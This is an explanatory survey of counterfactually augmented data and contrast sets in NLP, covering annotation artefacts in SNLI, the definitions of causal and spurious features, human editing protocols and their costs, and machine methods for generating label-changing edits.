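# Counterfactually augmented data and contrast sets: testing whether language models learn causal features

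## Annotation artefacts and what counts as a causal feature

A counterfactual edit is a small change to a text that makes a different label correct. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) use these edits to train and evaluate models. Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is a training set that contains both the original examples and their edited versions. A contrast set is a group of edited versions of one test example, used only for evaluation. Both took their present form around 2020, in response to a weakness in how the field scores its models.

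Researchers usually split one collection of labelled texts at random into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, on which they count its correct answers. Both sets therefore share the collection's peculiarities. If 90% of the training texts that contain some word carry the same label, roughly 90% of the test texts with that word will carry it too, and a model can score well on them by relying on the word alone. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call the underlying fault a systematic gap, meaning that the collection lacks whole classes of examples that the task allows, so no test example exposes a rule that would fail on them.

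Most of the evidence comes from two tasks. In sentiment classification, the model classifies a review as positive or negative. For example, "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat" is negative. In natural language inference (NLI), the model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock." It is neutral towards "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" and contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) chose these examples from the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) for *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* because all three hypotheses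 show traces of how people wrote them.

### What the 2018 studies found in SNLI

To create SNLI, crowd workers read Flickr photo captions, which served as premises, and wrote three hypotheses for each: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. The dataset has about 550,000 labelled pairs. Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the labels from the hypotheses alone. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor dataset with premises from more genres, the same method reached 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for guessing.

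In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network that saw only the hypothesis on ten NLI datasets. It reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI, and on six of the ten datasets it did better than always guessing the most common label. A model that sees only part of the input is called a partial-input baseline. Researchers still use such baselines. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), for example, includes one built on the pre-trained language model ELECTRA.

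Much of the signal comes from workers' shortcuts. Captions mostly describe people doing something, and the quickest way to contradict an activity is to say that the person is sleeping. Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of the occurrences of "sleeping" were in contradictions, as were 84% of those of "cat" and all 52 of "Nobody". Workers probably wrote about cats because so many of the photos showed dogs. Words such as "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment examples, in either the training set or the test set. Entailed hypotheses tend to be shorter and vaguer than their premises ("animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar), while neutral ones often add a purpose or a cause. The instructions may have encouraged this, because the sample in SNLI's guidelines changed two dogs running through a field to animals outdoors for entailment, and to puppies running to catch a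 stick for the neutral case. Gururangan and colleagues named such patterns annotation artefacts.

A high hypothesis-only score proves that the signal exists, but not that models given both sentences use it. The same group tested this by dividing the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The group concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The difference fits that conclusion but doesn't quite establish it, since the hypotheses that the classifier gets wrong may also be harder for other reasons. The full model must also have used a good deal more than the hypothesis-only signal, because it scored 72.7% on examples where the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero by construction.

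Not every hypothesis-only success comes from an artefact. Another of the ten datasets contains hypotheses about whether a participant in an event was sentient. The model of Poliak and colleagues correctly classified "Mr. Falls" as sentient and "The campaign" as not sentient, using knowledge about the world that a reader would also use.

Deleting the easy examples to remove artefacts can create new ones. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the remaining hypotheses with that word are all entailed or neutral, so the word now predicts those labels.

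### Why correlation cannot separate the two

Training adjusts a classifier until its outputs match the labels, and any feature that helps predict the label is useful for this. The word "sleeping" predicts contradiction and "excellent" predicts praise, and these associations look the same in the data because each is a conditional probability well above chance. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) point out in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* that the standard tools of statistical learning include no concept for calling one of them spurious.

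More data from the same source doesn't help. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, modelled a biased annotator as someone who draws from balanced examples, in which a given word goes with each of two labels half the time, and who rejects a share *r* of the examples that pair the word with label 0. For every example of the word with label 1 that survives, 1 − *r* examples with label 0 survive. The probability of label 1 given the word is therefore

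1 / (2 − *r*),

which is 0.5 without bias, 0.67 when *r* is 0.5 and 0.91 when *r* is 0.9. The size of the dataset does not enter into it. A larger sample only narrows the spread around the wrong value, so the artefact gets easier to detect and safer for a model to exploit. When they ran a significance test for such skew on every word in SNLI, they found many more suspect words than the 2018 studies had listed, including "for" and "to", which lean towards neutral.

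We can separate the cases by changing the feature, holding the rest of the text fixed, and checking whether the correct label changes. A causal feature is a part or property of the text that, if changed, would change the correct label. A spurious feature predicts the label in one dataset, but changing it would not change the correct label. An annotation artefact is a spurious feature that entered the dataset through the way its annotators wrote or chose examples. In a film review, replacing "excellent" with "awful" changes the correct label, but replacing "horror" with "romantic" normally doesn't. Yet Kaushik and colleagues found "horror" among the strongest negative words, and "romantic" among the strongest positive ones, in linear classifiers trained on film reviews.

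This work borrows the vocabulary of causal inference but not most of its methods. A full causal analysis would graph which variables affect which, state the assumptions under which data reveal an effect, and estimate the effect's size. An editor does none of this, relying instead on a reader's judgement of what the label would be after the change. The 2019 paper openly takes the philosophy without the mathematics, and Lipton (2022), in a talk of the same title, described the borrowing as done "gesturally".

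Gardner and colleagues, in *Competency Problems*, instead treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious in a language-understanding task. This includes the correlation between "amazing" and praise, because a competent speaker knows that "amazing" can be negated or sarcastic. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tested this view on the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive labels, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" preserves the label, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it.

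A feature can also affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose reviewers write "was delicious", "was disappointing", "wasn't delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often. Half of the sentences with "delicious" are then positive, so the word alone doesn't predict the label, but swapping it for "disappointing" always flips the label. The presence or absence of a correlation is therefore a poor guide to whether a feature is causal. Deciding which words to edit requires the interventional test, and that test requires knowledge of the task, as Eisenstein thinks any definition of spuriousness does.

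The SNLI words themselves are awkward for these definitions. Suppose the premise has a man playing a guitar and the hypothesis is "A man is sleeping." Change "sleeping" to "playing" and the label goes from contradiction to entailment, so in this pair the word is causal, even though it is a stock example of an artefact. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, deal with cases of this kind by measuring two things. Write *Y*(…) for the label that a text would have after an edit to feature *Xᵢ*. Then, averaged over contexts,

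probability of necessity = P( *Y*(*Xᵢ* ≠ *xᵢ*) ≠ *y* | *Xᵢ* = *xᵢ*, *Y* = *y* )

probability of sufficiency = P( *Y*(*Xᵢ* = *xᵢ*) = *y* | *Xᵢ* ≠ *xᵢ*, *Y* ≠ *y* ).

Necessity is the chance that removing the feature changes the label, and sufficiency is the chance that adding it produces the label. A director's name in a review is low on both. A negation word in NLI is high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because the label often depends on it, but only in combination with the premise. The same is true of "sleeping". The rule that predicts the label from the word without the premise is spurious. To expose that rule, an editor must leave "sleeping" in place and change the premise, for instance to a man asleep on a couch.

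### Whether the text or the label came first

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, sort NLP tasks by whether the text or the label came first. In parsing, a linguist annotates the structure of an existing sentence, so the text causes the label. In review classification, they take the reviewer's opinion to come first and produce the review, so the classifier predicts the cause from the effect.

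Whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label depends on whose label is meant. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, allow for both directions: a reviewer's sentiment shapes the words, but when an annotator reads the words and marks them positive, the text determines the label. By the same reasoning, both directions occur in SNLI. The worker was given the label before writing the hypothesis, which is how traces of the label got into the wording, while anyone who judges the finished pair infers the label from the text.

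*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a genre word can come to predict a film's rating. One is confounding, in which a common cause affects both the word and the rating. For example, fans of romantic comedies may give more generous ratings than fans of horror. The other is selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, then horror will predict high ratings in that dataset but perhaps not elsewhere.

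The causal direction between text and label also affects what an edit represents. If the text determines the label, editing the text changes the label's cause, but if the label shaped the text, the editor has to imagine the review that the same person would have written about the same film with the opposite opinion. Kaushik and colleagues use a toy linear model to argue that either kind of edit breaks the link between the label and the spurious feature, though they call this analysis speculative.

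Veitch and colleagues define exactly what it means for a predictor to ignore a property that should not matter, such as a review's genre. Let *X*(*z*) be the text as it would have been with that property set to *z*. A predictor *f* is counterfactually invariant if *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all *z* and *z*′. Ordinary data never contain both versions of a text, but invariance still implies a statistical pattern in such data, which depends on the causal direction. If the label shaped the text, an invariant model's predictions are independent of genre among reviews with the same rating. If the text determines the label, and genre and label are associated only through confounding, the predictions are independent of genre overall.

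### Label-changing and label-preserving edits

Each definition suggests an edit. A label-changing edit, the counterfactual edit described in the opening paragraph, alters a causal feature and keeps everything else. A label-preserving edit alters a feature that should not matter, so the correct label stays the same. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls tests built from label-changing edits sensitivity tests and those built from label-preserving edits invariance tests. A model that relies only on spurious features must fail a sensitivity test, because those features are the same in both versions while the correct labels differ.

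Linguists used minimal pairs long before machine learning adopted the idea. "Pat" and "bat", for example, differ in one sound, which shows that the two sounds are distinct in English. Winograd schemas, which Levesque and colleagues proposed in 2011 as a test of machine understanding, apply the same method to pronouns. In "People raise dogs because they are obedient", "they" means the dogs, but in "People raise dogs because they are afraid of thieves", it means the people. Poliak and colleagues included a dataset of this type among the ten they examined, and their hypothesis-only model scored 49.95% on a two-way choice, no better than guessing. Careful pairing should produce this result, but the best published result with the premise was only 49.5%, so the sentences may have been too hard for the models of the time.

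Other forerunners edited ordinary text. In 2007 Zaidan and colleagues deleted the passages that annotators had marked as reasons for a label, then trained classifiers to tell the original documents from the edited versions. In 2018 Lu and colleagues swapped gendered words, for example changing "he" to "she" in a sentence about a doctor who ran because he was late. Kaushik and colleagues then had crowd workers rewrite reviews and NLI pairs to fit a new label. In 2020 Gardner and colleagues, who cite the Winograd work as a precedent, had experts make similar edits to test examples.

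A short invented review shows how the edits work. Suppose a classifier adds up word weights and labels a review positive when the sum is above zero. The weights are −1 for "dull", +1 for "gripping", −2 for "horror", +2 for "romantic" and 0 for every other word.

| Version | Text | Correct label | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed example (the unedited original) | A dull horror film. I left halfway. | Negative | −3 | Negative |
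| Label-changing edit | A gripping horror film. I stayed to the end. | Positive | −1 | Negative |
| Label-preserving edit | A dull romantic film. I left halfway. | Negative | +1 | Positive |

The label-changing edit keeps "horror" but must also change the second sentence, or the review would contradict itself. This classifier would score 100% on a test set of reviews of dull horror films and gripping romantic ones, but it fails both edits. Changing its weights can fix one edit without fixing the other. With "dull" at −3, it classifies the romantic version correctly but still gets the gripping one wrong. With the genre weights cut to −0.5 and +0.5, it classifies all three versions correctly, though "horror" still lowers the score of every review that contains it.

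## Having people write the counterfactual edits

Kaushik and colleagues recruited their editors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They accepted US residents who had completed at least 500 earlier tasks and had an approval rate above 97%. 713 people took part, and 518 of them wrote edits that were included in the final dataset. The researchers ran pilots first to set the pay and improve the instructions.

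### From seed example to finished edit

The film reviews came from the 25,000 training reviews of IMDb, a standard sentiment dataset. The group dropped the longest 20% to keep the editing manageable and drew 2,500 of the remaining 20,000 at random, half positive and half negative. Two workers edited each review, with instructions to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes.

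The last two instructions are in tension. Workers must keep the review coherent, so they can't flip one sentence and leave the rest to contradict it, but they also can't make unnecessary changes, which rules out writing a new review. If a review has complaints in every paragraph, a coherent edit can't be very small.

Over four weeks the group read every edited review and rejected about 2%, because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. They approved neither edit for 60 of the original reviews. For each of the other 2,440, they kept one edit at random.

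NLI needs more edits per seed example because each pair has two texts to edit and two other labels to target. The group sampled 2,500 pairs from SNLI, balanced across the three labels. Workers kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, then in a separate task kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise. Only the premise edits pair the same hypothesis with all three labels, so that the label can no longer be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

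Three other workers then checked whether the label fitted each edited pair, and the researchers decided when the workers disagreed. The researchers kept a seed example only if it had valid edits of both texts for both new labels, which removed about 9% of the data.

| Edited examples kept | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1,707 | 245 | 488 |
| NLI pairs with a new premise | 3,332 | 400 | 800 |
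| NLI pairs with a new hypothesis | 3,332 | 400 | 800 |

In the pilots, editing took about 5 minutes for a review and about 4 for an NLI sentence. The group paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification, for a total of $10,778. That is about $0.94 for each of the 11,504 edits in the table, including the checks, the discarded work and the second edit of every review. At the listed rates, 15,000 revisions and 30,000 verifications would have cost $14,250, but one payment probably covered both new labels in an NLI task, which would lower the estimate to $11,000. The actual total is a better basis for budgeting a similar collection, which would also need to allow for the researchers' four weeks of reading.

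### What the editors changed

Kaushik and colleagues identified eight common patterns in the review edits.

| Pattern | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a fact into a hope | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Suggest sarcasm | "a deep and realistic view" | "a "deep" and "realistic" (who are they kidding?) view" |
| Insert a modifier | "Atlantis' landscape" | "Atlantis' predictable landscape" |
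| Replace a modifier | "highly fascinating" | "highly expected" |
| Insert a phrase | "hardly any action" | "hardly any action (or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes)" |
| Weaken with a qualifier | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
| Shift the perspective, here with a quantifier | "not all of the story makes full sense" | "some of the story makes sense" |
| Change the rating | "3 stars out of 10" | "8 stars out of 10" |

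Several of these edits keep the original opinion word ("fantastic", "deep", "intriguing"), so the score from a classifier that only adds up word weights would barely change. The most common edits were simpler. Workers who made a negative review positive most often removed words such as "bad", "worst" and "waste" and added "great", "good" and "best".

In NLI, workers often removed or added a detail. One premise describes a woman crouching on a river bank while washing dishes, and the hypothesis says she is doing this "while camping", which is neutral. Deleting those two words makes it an entailment. Workers also changed quantities. Given a premise about a lady accompanied by a baby and four other children, "The lady has three children" is a contradiction and "The lady has many children" is an entailment. Some premise edits give indirect evidence for the new label. The hypothesis "He is fishing"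 changes from neutral to contradiction when the premise is edited to say that the man on the river bank is standing there "with only a camera", though a strict reader might still call it neutral.

"Sleeping" is among the ten words that workers most often inserted into premises to turn a contradiction into an entailment, so the dataset contains edits that work against that SNLI artefact.

### How far two editors agree

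Since two people edited each review, Kaushik and colleagues could compare their choices. They marked every position in the original where an editor had replaced or inserted something, and computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of positions *A* and *B*:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

The average similarity between two editors' changes was 25.5%. It fell steadily as reviews got longer, from 41.6% for those of up to 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks) to 16.2% for those of more than 300. If both editors change the same number of positions, a similarity of 25.5% means that about 41% of each editor's changes coincide with the other's. For the longest reviews, the share is about 28%.

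This is low but well above chance. Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, measured the edit distance between these reviews and their edited versions at 0.156, or roughly a sixth of the text. Two editors who each changed a sixth of the positions at random would have a similarity of about 8 or 9%. Readers agree that some passages express the opinion but disagree about which of them to change, and a long review offers more ways to change the opinion.

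An edit therefore identifies one set of changes that flips the label, though other sets would too. It is decent evidence that the changed words together affect the label, but weak evidence that the unchanged words don't. The word "fantastic" in "supposed to be fantastic" was left unchanged, but it is still a causal feature by the definition in the previous section, because replacing it would also have changed the label. Anyone who treats the edited spans as the only causal features, and the rest as spurious, will misclassify such words. When only one of the two edits is kept, the features marked in the dataset also depend on chance.

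Kaushik and colleagues also deleted the edited spans from the training reviews and trained classifiers on what remained. Three simple models still scored between 57.8% and 60.2% on unmodified test reviews, while the language model BERT did no better than guessing. The group found it notable that the remaining text predicted the label at all, since that text is compatible with either label. Some of the signal is surely spurious, like the genre words. Because agreement between editors was low, some may also come from opinion words that a different editor would have changed.

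### Who edits, and how freely

Experts are faster than the crowd workers were. The researchers who wrote contrast sets for Gardner and colleagues took one to three minutes per edit for most of the sets, according to *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020). At that rate, a thousand edits take 17 to 50 hours. But there are few experts, and a training set needs thousands of edits.

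Many later projects used selected or trained workers. *CEBaB* (2022), a dataset of edited restaurant reviews, drew its 254 workers from people who had done well on its team's earlier projects. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) required workers to pass a test on the instructions first. Dixit and colleagues skipped such a test in one condition of an editing experiment, found the work poor and brought in computer science graduate students instead.

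The second choice is how much to prescribe. Kaushik and colleagues let workers flip the label however they liked, which shows what readers think matters but also lets workers repeat the same kinds of edit. In CEBaB, the worker must make a restaurant review positive or negative about one assigned aspect. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) lists the aspects as food, service, noise and ambiance, and describes the two versions of a review as differing in only one of them. An analyst therefore knows which aspect changed without having to infer it from the words.

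For *CONDAQA* (2022), a reading-comprehension dataset about negation, workers made three prescribed edits to a Wikipedia passage containing a negated statement: a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, a change to what the negation covers, and a version in which the negated event does happen. They also adjusted the rest of the passage where needed to keep it consistent. The team gave more than 15 rounds of expert feedback. According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), which uses CONDAQA as its main test, the dataset covers 1,289 passages and over 200 expressions of negation, from "not" and "un-" to "a lack of". Prescribing the edits ensures that every passage gets all three, but it misses any kind of change the designers didn't think of.

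The direction of the edits is easy to overlook. If people edit texts from only one label to the other, every edited text has the same label, so any trace of editing predicts that label. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) reused two collections of human edits: hate-speech edits that experts wrote in both directions, and sexism edits in which trained crowd workers only made sexist posts non-sexist.

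Collections also differ in how many edits they include per seed. Khashabi and colleagues asked workers for several and collected 17,323 questions in 4,064 clusters, each containing a seed question and its edits. Clusters had a mean of 4.3 questions and a median of 3. Several edits show more of the ways a text's label can change, and the worker has to read the source passage only once. The group expects each further edit to add less, because variants of one seed become too alike.

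### Whether editing is cheaper than writing

Khashabi and colleagues built their case for edits on cost. They took seeds from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions with passages that answer them, and asked workers to flip the answer by adding or removing at most four terms. Call *r* the cost of an edit divided by the cost of a new question. If a new question costs one unit, then a budget *b* buys *C* clusters of *c* questions each, where

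*b* = (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*) × *C*.

The group paid $0.20 per edited question and assumed a new one would cost $0.60, so *r* is about 0.33. The $0.60 is their guess at the price of a typical question-writing task, since they didn't know what BoolQ had cost. If a new question costs one unit, a cluster of one new question and three edits costs about two, and a budget of 1,500 units buys 3,000 questions instead of 1,500. At *r* = 0.6 it buys about 2,140. The group found that edited questions were the better purchase for training up to a ratio of roughly 0.6.

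In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) timed 19 professional annotators as they read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one per label. In one condition, the annotators started with empty text boxes. In two others, they edited either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence from Wikipedia. The researchers expected editing to be faster, but it took 3 to 4 minutes per prompt, the same as writing from scratch.

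Huang and colleagues concluded that if editing takes as long as writing, crowdsourced edits have no obvious value as training data under current protocols. They also found only about 70% as many distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences in the NLI part of the CAD dataset as in an equally large sample of SNLI. So even when an edit takes the same time as a new example, it adds less variety of language.

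Bowman's measurement is better evidence than Khashabi's estimate because it compares both kinds of work in the same pool of annotators. But his task was slightly different. His annotators had no labelled seed to flip, did not have to keep their changes small, and could delete the supplied text. They also averaged little more than a minute per hypothesis, while the crowd workers of Kaushik and colleagues, who had to make minimal edits, took 4 minutes per sentence.

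The cost of editing relative to writing new examples probably depends on the task. An NLI hypothesis is one short sentence, and most of the effort goes into deciding what would make it true or false, which an editor also has to do. Someone writing a new reading-comprehension question has to study a passage and find something in it to ask about, whereas an editor studies the passage but already has a question. NLI prices are consistent with this. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports costs of $1,791 and $1,445 for two sets of about 3,000 newly written examples each, or roughly $0.60 and $0.48 per example. The CAD dataset cost more, at about $0.94 per usable edit, although that price includes more checking.

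### Getting editors to vary their edits

Workers asked to flip a label with a small change often add "not" or swap in an antonym. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) blame the demand for minimal edits, which they say leads to simplistic changes whether people or machines do the editing. They propose a machine method that allows larger edits. Other researchers kept human editors but changed what the editors are shown.

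Dixit and colleagues had people edit 200 MultiNLI examples. Some editors saw only the premise and hypothesis. Others also saw three sentences that a search model had retrieved because they seemed to stand in the opposite relation to the premise, along with a warning not to rely on negations and antonyms. The editors who saw retrieved sentences changed the original wording much more. Their edit distance was 0.765, against 0.484 for the other group, and their self-BLEU, a measure of word overlap, was 0.092, against 0.313.

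The experiment can't show that the retrieved sentences caused the difference, because graduate students did the aided condition and crowd workers did the unaided one. For film reviews, the paper computes self-BLEU between an edit and its original. If it did the same here, both scores show that the edits were larger, not that they were more varied. An edit distance of 0.765 also seems large for a minimal change. Each example cost a modest $0.75, with a target wage of $15 an hour.

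Khashabi and colleagues had workers keep editing a question until RoBERTa, a language model trained on BoolQ, had low confidence in the correct answer, even if it still answered correctly. They used separate phases for "yes" and "no" questions after pilots showed that people use different strategies for the two.

For *IfQA* (2023), 188 crowd workers wrote new questions with counterfactual premises, and the team used two measures that would also be useful for editing, with almost no extra effort. It limited each worker to 30 questions, and it showed workers changing combinations of five examples from a larger pool, because they wrote poor questions without examples and a fixed set encourages imitation. The 518 successful editors of the CAD dataset averaged about 22 surviving edits each, but a few of them may have written hundreds in the same manner.

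### Failed edits and how to spot them

The most basic failure is an edit that leaves the old label correct. A reader can catch this, preferably one who doesn't know which label the editor intended. Khashabi and colleagues had three workers answer each edited question with "yes", "no" or "cannot be inferred", and dropped questions without a consistent majority. Because these workers could see all the versions of a question together, the group then had each question answered again in isolation. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) lists filtering out low-consensus edits as a normal step in manual work. Letting editors validate their own edits undermines this check, and it can happen by accident, as it did in 642 of some 15,000 cases in CEBaB.

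Texts that only partly change to the new label are harder to catch with a yes/no question. Raters for *CREST* (2023), a system that generates edits, scored validity out of 5 and gave full marks only if every phrase fit the new label. They scored naturalness separately, without knowing whether a person or a program had written the text. They agreed with each other more often about the human edits than about the generated ones.

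Needless rewriting increases the edit distance. If an editor turns "a dull horror film" into "a gripping romantic film", the label is right, but the genre has changed too, so the pair no longer isolates the opinion. Sen and colleagues measured an average distance of 2.42 tokens for the sexism edits and 6.68 for the hate-speech edits. Such averages help to find outliers, but they don't distinguish needless changes from those that coherence required. A limit of four terms suits a yes/no question but is far too low for a 200-word review.

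When editors reuse the same change, each edit is still valid, so the repetition shows only in counts across the dataset. "No" is among the ten words that workers for Kaushik and colleagues most often inserted to turn an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction. Sen and colleagues found that editors often made sexist posts harmless by deleting the gender words, which risks teaching a model that gender words make a post sexist. Dixit and colleagues scored each word in the CAD reviews for skew towards one label, with higher scores meaning stronger skew. "Great" scored 19.4 and "bad" 16.9, compared with 11.2 and 10.5 when they replaced the human edits with an equal number of their own machine-written ones. Both words express an opinion, so the skew alone doesn't make them artefacts, but it does show how much editors relied on a few words to flip labels.

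A classifier can look for traces of editing that nobody thought to count. BERT told edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, so the editors had left a recognisable style. On the NLI pairs, its accuracy was within about three points of the 66.7% it would get by always choosing the more common answer. Tests like these come after the money is spent, unless someone runs them on the first few hundred edits. Bowman and colleagues gave their annotators regular feedback during the work and told them to stop habits such as always writing shorter hypotheses for entailment than for contradiction.

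## Generating and checking edits by machine

A program that edits a text to change its correct label needs some information about what makes each label correct. Edited examples are supposed to teach a model that same information, so there would be little reason to collect them if a program already had all of it. Developers therefore rely on an imperfect source, such as a word list, a classifier trained on the unedited dataset, or a large language model, and many of the errors in generated edits come from that source.

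Editing by machine is attractive because it saves time. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) presents a program that edits a film review in about 15 seconds. At that speed, it could edit all 2,440 reviews in the CAD dataset in about ten hours, while crowd workers, at five minutes a review, would need about 200 hours.

### Word swaps and deletions

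The simplest generator uses a list of word pairs and replaces each listed word in a text with its partner. A list of gendered words gives label-preserving edits. The typical failure is a grammatical error, because English pronouns don't map one-to-one. For example, "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his".

To reverse a review's label by swapping words, a program must first find the words that determine the label. Wang and Culotta (2021) identify the words that seem to cause a review's sentiment and replace them with antonyms. Howard and colleagues compared this method with their own and gave examples of its failures. In two of them, the program replaced a word that usually carries an opinion but did not determine the label. One reviewer complains that a film is so watered down that "it's amazing they had the guts" to use the title *Wuthering Heights*. The program changes "amazing" to "unimpressive",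 and the review is as negative as before. Another reviewer writes "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast to play it" about a game he enjoyed. The program changes "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", and the review is still positive.

Rules can also delete words. In fact checking, a model classifies a passage of evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or being insufficient. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) used a parser to find and remove parts of the evidence that its sentences don't need to be grammatical, such as dates, adverbs and subordinate clauses. A passage stating that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 1935 refutes the claim that he did so in 2005. Without "in 1935", it neither supports nor refutes the claim. The edited passages read well, but the parser can't detect whether a deletion mattered to the claim,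 so the team asked human annotators whether the remaining evidence was enough.

### Masking and refilling

*AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the word list with a classifier. The method needs only a labelled dataset, with no human edits to learn from, and produces edited copies of the dataset's examples with new labels.

1. Train a classifier on the original dataset, and continue only with the examples that it labels correctly.
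2. Score each token (a word or part of a word) by how strongly it affects the classifier's output for the correct label. If *g*(*t*) is the gradient of that output with respect to the vector that represents token *t*, the score is *s*(*t*) = ‖*g*(*t*)‖ / Σ ‖*g*(*tⱼ*)‖, where the sum runs over all tokens in the input. A word made of several tokens gets the highest of their scores.
3. Blank out a fixed percentage of the words, starting with the highest scores.
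4. Give the remaining text and a new label to T5, a language model that fills in blanks, after fine-tuning it to restore blanked words from the label and the surrounding text.
5. Run the classifier from step 1 on the result, and keep the edit only if the classifier predicts the new label.

One of their seed examples has the premise "A group of men riding bicycles in a line" and the hypothesis "The men riding together", which the premise entails. Leaving the premise aside, suppose the gradients for the hypothesis's four words have the invented lengths 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.0. The scores are 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50, and blanking the two highest-scoring words leaves "The men ___". Given the label "neutral", the generator writes "The men are professionals". If the classifier also predicts "neutral", the edit is kept.

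The same seed produced "The men riding horses" as a contradiction. It also produced a new premise in which the men are "riding separately in a crowded bus", labelled as a contradiction of "The men riding together". That label is debatable, since men on one bus are in some sense riding together.

Step 4 has a difficulty of its own. The surrounding text often suffices to guess the missing words, so a generator trained only to restore them learns to ignore the label. Wen and colleagues added a penalty. Let *z* be the blanked words, *c* the remaining text and *y* the correct label. The training loss is

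*L* = − Σₜ log P(*zₜ* | *z*₍<ₜ₎, *c*, *y*) − α Σ₍*y*′≠*y*₎ Σₜ log(1 − P(*zₜ* | *z*₍<ₜ₎, *c*, *y*′)).

The first term rewards the generator for restoring "riding together" when the label is "entailment". The second penalises it for restoring those words when the label is "neutral" or "contradiction", and α sets the weight of the penalty. On SNLI, the penalty raised the share of outputs that reached the new label from 42.2% to 68.6%. The share was 23.7% for an untrained T5 filling random blanks.

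Ross and colleagues use the same components but add a search. Their program, MiCE, tries blanking different shares of the text, up to 55%, and uses binary search to find a small one. It writes 15 candidates at each of four sizes, keeps the three that the classifier rates most likely to have the new label, and edits those again, stopping at the first flipped prediction or after three rounds. On IMDb reviews, it flipped every prediction and changed 17.3% of the words on average. With an off-the-shelf T5 that had not been fine-tuned for the task, it still flipped 99.5% of predictions but changed 36% of the words, so fine-tuning mainly makes the edits smaller.

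### Control codes, retrieval and constraints

The user of a controlled generator chooses what kind of edit it makes. *Polyjuice* (2021) is a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on pairs of original and edited sentences from several datasets. The user supplies a sentence and a code such as "negation", "insert" or "delete", and the model produces an edit of that type. *Tailor* (2022) also requires the user to specify the change, using codes for meaning.

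Wen and colleagues point out that Polyjuice doesn't aim for any particular label, so people still have to label its output. This drawback is limited because checking an edit costs less than writing one. In the CAD project, a single check cost $0.15 and a revision $0.65, though the saving shrinks if three people check each edit and many of the edits don't change the label. Dixit and colleagues object more to Polyjuice's control codes, because a fixed set restricts the kinds of edit a dataset can contain.

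Their own system, CORE, uses existing text to vary its edits. They trained a retriever to place a text close to its counterfactual edit and far from its paraphrases, using 1,700 human edits for film reviews and the opposing hypotheses already in MultiNLI for inference. Given a sentence, the retriever searches several million others for ones that seem to have the opposite label. CORE extracts the content words from these sentences and passes them to the language model GPT-3, along with the seed example, four worked examples and the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave their crowd workers.

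One MultiNLI premise gives someone's taxes as "a hundred and thirty five", and the hypothesis is "My taxes are $135". Without retrieval, GPT-3 changed the hypothesis to "My taxes are not $135." Given words from a retrieved sentence about a sister who had spent "over $2,000" on a computer she would "probably never use", it wrote "My taxes are probably over $135". The second edit avoids the obvious negation, but the borrowed "probably" makes the contradiction less definite. Such noise is the usual weakness of retrieval. Dixit and colleagues left out neutral examples because including them made the retrieved sentences too unreliable.

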